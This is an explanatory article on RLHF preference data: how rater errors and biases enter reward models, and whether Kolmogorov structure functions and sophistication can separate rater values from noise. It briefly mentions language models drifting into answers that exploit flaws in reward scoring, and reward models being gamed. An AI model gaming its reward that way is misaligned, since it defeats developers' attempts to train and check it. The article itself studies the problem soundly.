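# Separating human values from rater noise with algorithmic statistics

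## How do rater errors get into a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluent prose, but no particular tendency to follow instructions or avoid harm. Developers therefore ask raters which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and record their choices as preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from this data to score any answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

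Raters get tired, misread, follow private habits and share prejudices, and some of this ends up in the scores. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of mathematics that grew out of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, offers a general way to divide data into regularities and noise. Whether this division can also separate what raters value from their mistakes depends on the kinds of mistakes they make.

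### From a comparison to a score

One prompt in MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors to consider. The other uses 53 words to say, in essence, that it depends on the recipient's taste. Suppose a rater reads both and picks the long one. Developers ask for such choices because people can judge an answer even when they couldn't write a better one, as Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a 2026 course on RLHF. The rater may also record how strong the preference is, but most developers train on only one bit, which records that the rater chose the long answer over the short one.

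The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, the one that predicts words, has given way to a layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

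Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73 per cent, a lead of 2 gives 88 and a lead of 3 gives 95. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

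Errors get in at this step. Suppose the scores currently put the short necklace answer 2 points ahead, and a rater mistakenly marks the long one as chosen. The formula gives that label a probability of 12 per cent. A label's effect on the gap between the scores is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so the mistaken label has an effect of 0.88, against 0.12 for a label that agrees with the scores. One mistake therefore offsets about seven correct labels. The effects balance when 88 per cent of the labels on such pairs favour the short answer and 12 per cent the long one. The formula can express disagreement only through the size of the gap, so a 73-to-27 split among raters becomes a gap of 1 whether the 27 misread the answers or wanted something different.

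Comparisons also come in groups when raters rank several answers together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them, so a rater who misreads one answer can spoil eight comparisons.

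### Reward models and AI judges in 2026

In the classic arrangement, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give higher-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point so that it doesn't drift into answers that merely exploit flaws in the scoring. Developers still use this arrangement. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, runs RLHF against a publicly available reward model and collects no new human labels.

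Other developers have changed the scorer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA language model, favours generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, arguing that they generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder to game. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses one trained partly on human preference data. It compares every pair among 16 answers to a prompt, and the developers add a bonus for concise answers of good quality. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the single-number reward model for tasks that are hard to check automatically. Instead, the language model judges its own answers against written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. Developers can do without a reward model where a program can check correctness. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies this choice by saying that a reward model's noise "could dominate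 the gradient signal".

Many of the labels now come from AI models instead of people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists widely used datasets, including UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 compared the responses. AI judges guided by human-verified examples labelled data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the family of reward models that includes *Rufus-Air*'s scorer. A language model can therefore learn from a reward model that learned from an AI judge, with only indirect input from human raters.

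AI judges make errors of their own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that when researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65 per cent of cases. In another test, the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list from each answer in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version better 21 times out of 23, and GPT-4 did so twice. Those models are long out of date, but this kind of error matters here because it is biased in one direction and a rule of a few words can describe it.

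### Four reasons for one label

In the necklace example, suppose there is a common standard by which the better answer is the one that gives useful advice without padding, and that the short answer is better by this standard. Why did a rater still choose the long one?

A rater may make a random error, such as clicking the wrong response or losing track halfway through a comparison. The label then departs from the rater's own standard, and the same rater would probably choose differently the next day. No short rule would describe which pairs have these errors.

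Or perhaps this rater, unlike the others, picks whatever answer contains a numbered list, whether the question is about jewellery or tax law. This rater-specific quirk is stable and easy to state.

A shared bias would show up across the whole rater pool. For example, many raters mistake length for thoroughness and choose a longer answer even when the extra 300 words add nothing they would call useful on a second look.

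Finally, the rater may reject the standard. Someone who thinks an assistant should lay out the considerations and help people decide for themselves could find the short reply dismissive. This rater has different values and has not made a mistake.

In each case the reward model receives the same bit. Repeating the question would help expose a random error, and comparing many of one rater's labels with other people's would expose a quirk. A shared bias is much harder to tell from a shared value, because both produce the same pattern in nearly everyone's labels.

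### How often raters disagree

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compiled error rates for preference data from earlier work. They call a preference noisy when it disagrees with a ground truth such as an expert's verdict. The rates for human raters, which they attribute to crowd workers, range from 19 to 37 per cent. The highest rate they list, about 42 per cent, is for AI judges on a dataset from Meta.

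The source of the human figures does not fully support this. The figures come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and measure how often two labellers disagreed. The labellers were mostly graduate students, and no one with more authority decided which of them was right. The 19 per cent figure excludes ties, while the 37 per cent figure includes them and so counts it as a disagreement when one labeller chose "tie" and the other chose "A is better".

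Subtracting the agreement rates published in other work from 100 gives comparable figures. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compares people with each other on summaries of Reddit posts. *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *RMB* (2024) do the same with raters who judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and *TaP* (2025) does so on a sample of 300 pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares crowd workers with researchers at the AI company Anthropic. *DualEval* (2026) compares models with people on questions from a public voting site, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compares them with participants who judged answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten of those participants judged the same pairs again three days later.

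| Who is compared | Data | Disagreement (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, twice | Participants' own queries | 32 | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| Rater with rater | Reddit summaries | 28 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| Rater with rater | InstructGPT prompts | 27 (training raters), 23 (others) | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
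| Rater with rater | MT-Bench, first turn | 19 without ties, 37 with | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
| Rater with rater | Safe RLHF | 31 helpfulness, 33 safety, 38 both at once | *Safe RLHF* |
| Rater with rater | RMB | 30 helpfulness, 14 harmlessness | *RMB* |
| Rater with rater | TaP sample | just over 20 | *TaP* |
| Rater with researcher | Anthropic dialogues | about 37 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
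| AI judge (GPT-4) with rater | MT-Bench, first turn | 15 without ties, 34 with | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
| Reward model with rater | Public votes, ties excluded | 12.5 to 28.5 (proprietary), 29 to 43 (public) | *DualEval* |
| Reward model with rater | Participants' own queries, strong preferences only | 41 (off the shelf), 27 (trained on such data) | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |

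When participants repeated a judgement, they contradicted their earlier answer 32 per cent of the time, which is as high as most of the figures for disagreement between two different people. The figure comes from 75 repeated judgements, and it seems to count a change from a preference to a tie as a reversal. Participants kept 59 per cent of the preferences they had first called slight and 74 per cent of those they had called strong.

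Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found the same instability in ratings on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical material differed by 15 points or more, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference and another 14 to preferences the rater had made up on the spot. Such labels may not reflect even the rater's own standard.

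Very high agreement between raters can partly result from data cleaning. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their dataset, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They had first kept only the three closest judgements for each pair and dropped the pair if even these were far apart. Zhang and colleagues kept every rating in HelpSteer2, a related dataset, and found a kappa of 0.389.

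### Why disagreement is not error

The noise rate (η) is the share of labels that contradict a given rule. It differs from the rate at which raters disagree with each other. If two raters apply the same standard and each errs independently at rate η, they disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens at a rate of 2η(1 − η). InstructGPT's 27 per cent disagreement rate would then correspond to an η of about 16 per cent. This formula doesn't hold if the raters' errors are correlated. For example, two raters who always prefer the longer answer never disagree, however often they are wrong. In the *TaP* sample, AI judges agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, well above the human rate, which could reflect either accuracy or shared habits.

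Raters can also disagree when none of them has made an error. They disagreed on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, not counting ties and slight preferences. Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed samples of these pairs and found that differing tastes in length contributed to 38 and 44 per cent of the disagreements, respectively. Errors in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14 and 24 per cent. Unclear prompts were another cause, and a pair could have several causes. Reward models trained in the standard way still scored the two answers in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which raters agreed.

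Some of the disagreement behaves like random error. In the Reddit data, using the majority verdict of three labellers instead of one labeller's verdict raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, as expected if some errors cancelled out. The gain is modest, though, and a majority vote doesn't correct a bias that most labellers share.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that disagreement among raters is noise if they stand in for the developers, whose view is the target. But if raters represent the public, their differences may be part of what the developers should record.

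### Patterned labels and coin flips

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation and treats only systematic variation as learnable by a model. Kolmogorov complexity makes this distinction exact. An object's Kolmogorov complexity (K) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

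A rater who always chooses the answer on the left in 1,000 pairs produces a record of 1,000 L's, which a one-line program can print. If the rater tosses a coin for each pair instead, the record is still 1,000 letters long, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. This is because there are 2^1000 possible records and fewer than 2^991 programs of 990 bits or less, so fewer than one record in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits.

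A third rater always picks the longer answer. This rater's sequence of L's and R's may look as disorderly as the coin tosses, but a program that is given the answers can reproduce every label with the rule "choose the longer."

Random errors are like the coin tosses in that a description of the data has to list them one by one. Algorithmic statistics uses this to divide data into a model and noise. But a quirk such as "prefer numbered lists" has a short description, and so does a bias toward length. A sincere conviction about what an assistant owes the person asking may have one too. Description length alone therefore can't separate patterned mistakes from values, or determine which of them a reward model should reproduce.

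## How does algorithmic statistics divide data into a model and noise?

Andrey Kolmogorov proposed the division at a conference in Tallinn in 1973, according to *Algorithmic Statistics* by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi. His only written record of it is an abstract of a few lines from 1974, so Vereshchagin and Vitányi had to rely on the memories of people who had heard him speak when they worked out the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. The information theorist Tom Cover told them of "many long hours" spent trying to see the motivation.

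Algorithmic statistics describes a body of data in two parts. The first is the model, a collection of possible data that contains the observed data. The second is the noise, the information that picks out the observed data from that collection. The theory specifies which collection to choose.

### One dataset instead of a source

Statisticians usually treat data as the output of a source, such as a coin with an unknown bias, and judge a method by its average performance over everything the source might produce. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give a case where this goes wrong. Suppose 100,000 flips of a fair coin all come up tails. A method that outputs "a fair coin" is right about the source, but it is a bad method because the data look nothing like the output of a fair coin.

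Kolmogorov's approach compares one model with one dataset, so it doesn't require raters, or anything else, to behave like a random process. The overview *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) stresses that the theory's central function is specific to a single given sequence and would be different for another sequence.

In *Algorithmic statistics*, a survey of the field's first forty years, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) start from an experiment that nobody can repeat, and they admit that this is oversimplified. Experimenters often can repeat their experiments, and people tend to care more about next month's oil price than about a neat account of past prices. Both points apply to preference data, since developers can go back to their raters and a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. But a developer with one file of labels from one pool of raters still has to decide what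 in that file is worth learning, and the theory addresses that question.

### Sets as models

In the standard version of the theory, a model of some data x is a finite set S that has x among its members. The complexity of the model, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that prints the complete list of members and then stops. Anyone who has the list can find x from its position, which takes log|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members and the logarithm has base 2. The two-part code for x consists of the program and the position, and its length is

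K(S) + log|S|.

This is one way of describing x, so it can't be shorter than K(x), the length of the shortest description of any kind. (Statements like this hold up to a constant that depends on the programming language.)

Suppose a rater picks the left-hand answer in 800 of 1,000 comparisons, with no pattern in which ones. One model is the set of all sequences of 1,000 L's and R's. Describing this set takes very few bits, but identifying the rater's sequence within it takes 1,000 bits. Another model is the set of sequences with exactly 800 L's. Stating the number 800 takes about 10 bits, and identifying the sequence among the set's roughly 2^717 members takes about 717 more, for a total of about 727 bits.

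Ordinary statistics has a counterpart to the second model. The number of heads in a series of tosses is a "sufficient statistic" for the coin's bias, because once that number is known, the order of the heads and tails gives no further information about the bias. As Gács and colleagues explain, this older notion is an average over a family of possible coins, while the algorithmic one relates a single sequence to a single set.

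### The structure function

A larger budget for the model allows a smaller set. The structure function records the best available trade:

h_x(α) = min { log|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }.

h_x(α) is the number of bits needed to pick out x given the best model of complexity at most α. When α is very small, the best model may be the set of all sequences of the same length as x. Once α reaches about K(x), the program can print x itself, so the model can be {x} and h_x(α) is zero.

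Between these ends, the total α + h_x(α) can't fall below K(x), so the curve stays on or above a diagonal that Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the sufficiency line. The curve also falls by at least about one bit for every bit added to α, because we can always cut the list of members in half and say which half contains x. This moves one bit from x's position in the list into the model. Because the reverse move is not always possible, Vereshchagin and Shen prefer the larger set when two codes are equally long.

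A set is a sufficient statistic for x if its two-part code is as short as K(x). There are usually many such sets, and the one with the lowest complexity is the minimal sufficient statistic. It lies where the curve first reaches the diagonal. Vereshchagin and Vitányi identify its K(S) bits with the meaningful information in the data and the remaining log|S| bits with noise. Models to the left of the minimal sufficient statistic leave out some of the structure. To the right, the curve follows the diagonal, and each additional bit in the model describes one bit of noise.

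The sophistication of x is the complexity of its minimal sufficient statistic, or, in the words of *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022), the information needed "to grasp all structures" of the string. It can be very different from K(x). A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000 bits but a sophistication close to zero, because the set of all such sequences is a sufficient statistic. In Kolmogorov's abstract, high complexity alone makes an object random only in a "negative" sense. The object is random in the positive, probabilistic sense if its curve reaches the diagonal at a small α.

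In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi defines sophistication for a wider class of models, in which a program f turns an input d into the data x. The program is the model and the input is the noise. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(f) for which K(f) plus the length of d equals K(x). Vitányi requires f to halt on every input. Without this condition, a universal program, which runs any other program fed to it, would count as a model of everything. Because a universal program is short, the whole description of the data could move into d, and every object would have a sophistication of about zero. With the condition, finite sets, probability distributions and programs all give the same amount of meaningful information, up to a term on the order of the logarithm of the data's length.

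### Why the shortest code also gives the best fit

Why should a short two-part code indicate a good model? The theory has a separate measure of fit, the randomness deficiency:

δ(x | S) = log|S| − K(x | S),

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has the list S as input. As with the coin tosses, short descriptions are too few to go round, so most members of a set have a deficiency close to zero, and fewer than one in 2^c has a deficiency above c. A large deficiency shows that x has some simple property that most other members lack. A row of 1,000 L's belongs to the set of all sequences of that length, for example, but its deficiency there is nearly 1,000 bits.

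A model can be poor even when the data have a low deficiency in it. For example, data x always have a deficiency of zero in the set {x}, which contains only x. Vereshchagin and Shen give a less obvious example. Let x and y be separate records of 1,000 coin tosses, and let the model be the set of all sequences except y. The record x is typical of this set. But stating the model takes 1,000 bits, all of which describe y, which is unrelated to x. The two-part code for x is therefore 2,000 bits long instead of 1,000.

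So a good fit can come with a long code. The main theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi is that a short code can't come with a needlessly bad fit. Write β_x(α) for the smallest deficiency that any set of complexity at most α can achieve. Then

β_x(α) = h_x(α) + α − K(x),

up to terms of order log n in both α and the value, where n is the length of x. The height of the curve above the diagonal is therefore the deficiency of the best-fitting model at that level of complexity. A set that gives the shortest two-part code within the limit also fits the data about as well as any set within the limit can. This holds for every string, and not merely with high probability. It also holds when the limit is too tight for any fully adequate model.

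The proof starts from the gap between two quantities. Call the number of bits by which a two-part code exceeds K(x) its excess. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the excess minus the deficiency is

K(S) + K(x | S) − K(x) = K(S | x),

which is the amount of information in the model that doesn't come from the data. In the coin example it is the 1,000 bits that specify y.

Suppose this gap is k bits for some set S with complexity i and 2^j members. Given x, a program could list all the sets of this complexity and size that contain x, and then name S by its place in the list. Naming S takes k bits, so the list must contain about 2^k sets. In the coin example, there is one such set for each possible y.

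This abundance makes a simpler model possible. There are about 2^i sets of complexity i, with at most 2^j members each, and therefore about 2^(i+j) places in all. A string that appears in 2^k of the sets takes up 2^k places, so only about 2^(i+j−k) strings can appear that often. A program can collect those strings as it finds them and pack them into new sets of 2^j members. It fills about 2^(i−k) of these, and i − k bits are enough to say which one contains x. (Vereshchagin and Shen avoid a surplus of half-filled sets by also collecting strings that have appeared half as often as required.)

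The new set is as small as S and k bits simpler, so its excess is no larger than the deficiency of S. A model with a correspondingly short code can therefore match any fit achieved within the limit, as the theorem requires. In the coin example, the improved model is the set of all sequences, without the pointless exclusion of y.

The theorem matters because nobody can search for the best fit directly. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no program can produce estimates that only fall, or only rise, toward the smallest deficiency. A program can approach the shortest two-part code from above by running candidate programs and keeping the shortest code found so far, but there is no general way to know when the shortest has been found. Their results concern all computable models, a different class from the ones statisticians normally use. They describe these results as "pristine truths that hold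 in a platonic world" and intend them as a guideline for more ordinary classes.

### From strings to preference data

No published work appears to apply the structure function to preference data. The closest precedent is *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* by Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), which defines a structure function for labelled data, such as images marked "cat" or "dog". The inputs are given, and only the labels need to be described. For preference data, the inputs would be the prompts and answers, and the labels would be the raters' choices, which form the string x. The program for a model can then use the answers, as it did for the rater who always picks the longer one.

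Achille and colleagues add the restriction that the model must predict each label from that label's input alone. Suppose a file listed all the comparisons that the left-hand answer won before all the ones that it lost. A program could reproduce every label from the position where the list switches over, but that number wouldn't help with a new pair of answers. A model with access to the whole file may also use information from the file that the model itself doesn't contain, so its complexity would understate how much there is to learn. Under the restriction, the model itself must contain the shared structure. The restriction also partly answers Vereshchagin and Shen's worry about prediction, because a rule that works on one pair at a time can at least be applied to a new pair.

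For labels assigned at random, the structure function is a straight line. From the start, each bit added to the model removes one bit of noise, because the model can only memorise the labels. Achille and colleagues call fitting such labels "a complex memorization task, but a trivial learning task".

### A rule with 250 exceptions

As an example with invented numbers, suppose raters have labelled 1,000 comparisons. A 60-bit program can state a rule that gives a verdict on each comparison. The raters' labels contradict the rule in 250 cases, so the noise rate η is 25 per cent.

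Let the model be the set of all label sequences that depart from the rule in exactly 250 places. To state it, a program needs the rule, at 60 bits, and the number of exceptions, which takes about 10 bits because it could be anything from 0 to 1,000. The set has one member for each way of choosing 250 comparisons out of 1,000. The position therefore takes

log C(1000, 250) ≈ 806 bits,

where C(1000, 250) is the number of such choices. The total is 60 + 10 + 806 = 876 bits, against 1,000 for a plain list of the labels. This is the coin example in another form, because marking each comparison as "agrees" or "departs" gives a sequence of 1,000 marks of which 250 are of one kind.

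The model consists of the rule and the number of exceptions, 250, and takes 70 bits. The noise is the 806 bits that identify which comparisons are the exceptions. The noise rate is therefore part of the model. Although three labels in four follow the rule, the noise part is more than eleven times as long as the model, because listing scattered exceptions takes many bits.

Assume that the exceptions follow no further pattern and that no other description of the labels is shorter than 876 bits. Several sets are then sufficient statistics:

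| Model | Model (bits) | Noise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences of 1,000 labels | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequences with exactly 250 departures from the rule | 70 | 806 | 876 |
| One of 2^100 equal slices of that set | 170 | 706 | 876 |
| Only the observed labels | 876 | 0 | 876 |

A model that contains only the observed labels fits them perfectly, and its total of 876 bits is as short as possible, so it is sufficient. It is not minimal, because 806 of those bits record which labels happened to depart from the rule and would be useless for predicting the next comparison. The slice in the third row has the same fault on a smaller scale, since 100 of its bits only narrow down where the exceptions fall. The total doesn't distinguish these three models, so the theory selects the simplest, which has 70 bits. The sophistication of the labels is therefore 70 bits.

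The structure function shows the same split as a curve, plotting the least noise a program can leave against the program's maximum length. Suppose that part of the rule is useless without the rest. A program limited to 69 bits can do no better than record 69 of the labels, which leaves 931 bits of noise. At 70 bits the program can hold the whole rule, and the noise drops to 806 bits. Each further bit of program then removes one bit of noise, until none is left at 876 bits. Real regularities probably have parts that are useful separately, which would replace the single drop with several smaller ones.

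If the assumption about the exceptions is wrong, randomness deficiency will reveal it. Suppose the 250 exceptions are exactly the comparisons about tax law, and specifying this takes 30 bits. A program that already has the 70-bit model can then produce the labels from those 30 bits instead of 806, so the deficiency is about 776 bits. The better model is the rule with an amendment for tax law, which takes about 90 bits and leaves no noise. A 30-bit amendment needs to remove only 19 of the 250 exceptions to shorten the total description, whether it describes something raters value or a bias they share.

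Whether a rule is worth including also depends on the amount of data. At a noise rate of 25 per cent, the 60-bit rule saves only about 0.19 bits per comparison, so it takes about 340 comparisons to offset the bits needed to state it. With 100 comparisons and 25 exceptions, the two-part code would be about 145 bits, longer than the plain list. Even if the raters had exactly this rule in mind, a dataset that small wouldn't justify including it. With 1,000 comparisons, the rule stops shortening the description at about 350 exceptions.

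These figures are more exact than the theory allows. For 1,000 labels, log n is about 10 bits, and the theorem holds only up to some unspecified multiple of that, so a difference of a dozen bits between two models is not meaningful. The saving of 124 bits is more substantial, but it depends on using a programming language in which the rule takes 60 bits.

### The same code in terms of a reward model

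The division works in much the same way for a reward model, which gives probabilities instead of a set of allowed label sequences. For a probability model P, −log P(x) replaces log|S|. With base-2 logarithms, this equals the Bradley-Terry training loss summed over all the comparisons, so the summed loss is the length in bits of the noise part of a two-part code.

In the example, a reward model could score the rule's preferred answer 1.1 points above the other in every pair, which gives it a 75 per cent probability of being chosen. The loss for the 1,000 labels would then be about 811 bits, close to the 816 bits that the set model needs for the number of exceptions and their positions.

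The loss leaves out the other part of the code, the bits that describe the model itself. Vereshchagin and Vitányi note that with no limit on complexity, the best-fitting model is the one that puts all its probability on the observed data, as in the last row of the table. The structure function avoids this by setting a limit first and then finding the best fit within it.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this picture to language models in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. They treat the trained network as the model and the text, encoded with the network's predictions, as the remainder. They predict that a small network should capture the patterns that recur everywhere, such as syntax, because these save the most bits. Larger networks should add common facts and then rare ones, and a network more complex than the minimal sufficient statistic should begin to store noise. They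 tested part of this by training networks of different sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Small networks learned only the facts above a certain frequency, however long they trained. The experiment supports the predicted order of learning, but it did not test mislabelled comparisons. If the same order holds for preference data, a reward model of limited capacity would first learn whichever patterns affect the most labels.

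### A proposal on an alignment forum

The structure function has come up in discussions of AI alignment, though for a different purpose. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems* (April 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, the user Q Home argues that people care only about things they could in principle easily understand or influence, and that a measure of how easy things are to understand could therefore help keep an AI system from interfering with what people value. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel commented that "the idea you are looking for is the Kolmogorov structure function".

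Q Home replied that the proposal needed a measure of complexity that works across different kinds of model and a way to find the same object, such as a diamond, in two different models of the world. The structure function might supply the measure, but Q Home asked whether it could also find the object. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that algorithmic statistics looked like a good fit for this too, since two codes can describe different sets that contain the same data.

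Q Home objected that the structure function deals with programs that generate sets and "doesn't say anything about the internal structure of the programs". For example, Q Home said, a program that accounts for a long video of dogs might simulate atoms, with a dog being a stable cloud of them, and the structure function wouldn't help anyone find that cloud. Gietelink Oldenziel called this a very good question, said there was no time to answer it in detail, and linked to further papers.

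Q Home is right about the definitions. K(S) and |S| depend only on which sequences the set contains, so two programs that print the same list count as the same model, even if they work differently inside. Knowing that two sets both contain the video doesn't tell us which part of one program corresponds to which part of the other.

The objection also applies to preference data, though neither of them was discussing it. Suppose the 60-bit rule in the example is to prefer the answer with more useful advice unless the other answer is much longer. Perhaps 40 of the bits express what the raters value and 20 express a bias toward longer answers. The theory separates all 60 bits from the scattered exceptions, but it has no way to separate the 40 from the 20.

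## Does every dataset have one correct division?

In the example of 1,000 labels, the rule went into the model and the positions of its 250 exceptions went into the noise. That division depended on two choices that the theory leaves open: using a programming language in which the rule takes 60 bits, and accepting only codes of exactly the minimum length. Other choices can put the whole rule into the noise, or all 876 bits into the model.

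### How close to the shortest is close enough?

Because the theory ignores constants and logarithmic terms, we have to count a two-part code as "shortest" if its length is within some margin of K(x), called the slack. The minimal sufficient statistic is then the simplest set whose two-part code is within the slack of K(x).

For some strings, the complexity of the minimal statistic depends heavily on how much slack we allow. Vereshchagin (2010), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, proves that there are strings of length 2k and complexity about k whose curve leaves the diagonal at a very small angle. For these strings, a slack of ε bits lowers the complexity of the minimal statistic from k to about k − εk/a, where a sets the angle. Take k = 10,000 and a = 100. The minimal statistic has 10,000 bits with no slack, 5,000 with 50 bits of slack, and almost none with 100. Even an unavoidable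 error the size of the logarithm of the string's length, about 14 bits here, changes the complexity by about 1,400 bits.

Preference data could behave similarly if it contained many weak regularities. Suppose raters have 20 small habits, and that each takes 30 bits to state and removes 35 bits of noise. The shortest code includes all 20, in a 600-bit model. Leaving one out makes the model 30 bits simpler and the whole code only 5 bits longer. A developer who allows 10 bits of slack can therefore drop two habits and get a 540-bit model, while one who allows 100 bits can drop all 20 and find no structure.

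The rule with 250 exceptions is less fragile. Removing it lengthens the code from 876 bits to 1,000, so among the models considered so far, any slack below 124 bits leaves the rule in place. Vereshchagin and Shen prove more generally that at such a corner, where the curve falls steeply just before it reaches the diagonal, all the sets contain essentially the same information, because a short program can turn any one of them into any other. This need not hold where the curve runs along the diagonal. For a string of coin tosses, one model might fix the left half and leave the right half open, and another might do the reverse. The two models are equally simple and equally large, but they contain entirely different information.

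### A model that fits almost everything

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, think it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively. In slides on the same work, *The problem of Sophistication*, they say that a measure of structure should change by no more than a constant when the language changes, as K(x) does. Sophistication can change by more than that, because a constant change in the length of a model can move its code into or out of the permitted slack, and the model selected instead may be very different.

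One of their two problems is underfitting, in which structure ends up in the noise. Vitányi's requirement that the model halt on every input doesn't prevent this. Bloem and colleagues describe a program that runs any other program, but stops it after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no realistic computation would reach the limit. The program always halts, so Vitányi's condition allows it, but for ordinary data it works just like a universal program.

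The same trick works with sets. In the running example, let the model be the set of all sequences of 1,000 labels that some program of at most 876 bits can print within the time limit, which includes the raters' labels. Suppose the instructions for listing this set take 40 bits and the number 876 takes another 10, so the model takes 50 bits. Picking out the raters' labels takes about 876 more, for a total of 926, which is 50 bits above the minimum. A developer who allows a total that far above the minimum must prefer this 50-bit model to the 70-bit one. The raters' standard is now part of the 876 bits that count as noise. If the standard took 6,000 bits to state instead of 60, and there were enough labels to justify it, a model of this kind would still need only a few bits more than 50.

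The other problem is overfitting. Bloem and colleagues show that some languages add a fixed number of bits to the code for every model except one that contains only the observed data. If the language adds 200 bits, the 70-bit model would have a total code of 1,076 bits, against 876 for the model that lists the labels. If the slack is less than 200 bits, only the list qualifies, and the sophistication of the labels is 876 bits.

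Nobody would choose a language with such a length penalty to describe raters' choices, so the overfitting result mainly shows that the definition needs some account of which languages are reasonable. The underfitting problem is harder to dismiss, because a program that runs other programs under a time limit is short in most languages, and its length doesn't grow with the data. Bloem and colleagues believe that an unambiguous separation of structure from accident is "a lost cause", but they call their arguments for this wider conclusion informal and say they would be happy to be wrong.

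### Optimal models that have nothing to do with the data

Even a model with the right size and complexity can contain the wrong information. Suppose a program runs all programs of at most m bits, lists their outputs as they appear, and eventually lists 13 strings. Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, we can split the list into sets containing the first eight strings, the next four and the last one. Vereshchagin and Shen call sets made this way standard descriptions. They prove that for any model of any string, some standard description of that string is about as simple and has about as short a two-part code.

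This is a problem because standard descriptions don't capture anything about the string. A standard description with a complexity of i bits contains the same information as the number of strings with complexity at most i. That number is enough to solve the halting problem, which is to determine which programs eventually stop, for programs up to about i bits long. Vereshchagin and Shen write that this "looks like a failure". Their example is an old recording covered in scratches. Two different recordings could produce the same minimal sufficient statistic, so it may not be the original sound we hoped to recover. Likewise, labels from raters comparing jewellery advice and from raters comparing legal advice could lead to the same optimal model, which would contain nothing about jewellery or law.

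Vereshchagin gives an example in which a natural model and an unnatural one are both minimal sufficient statistics. The data consist of a string y followed by k random bits, and the natural model is the set of all strings of that length that begin with y. The unnatural model adds every string of the same length with complexity below k. There are fewer than 2^k of these, so the set at most doubles in size and the noise grows by no more than one bit. For a suitable y, the larger set is also no more complex than the original, even though it includes many strings unrelated to y.

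The proposed fix is to accept only strong models. A set A is an ε-strong model for x if some program of at most ε bits turns x into A and halts on every input. For the rater who picked the left-hand answer 800 times out of 1,000, the set of all sequences with 800 L's is strong, because a short program can count the L's in any record and list every sequence with the same number.

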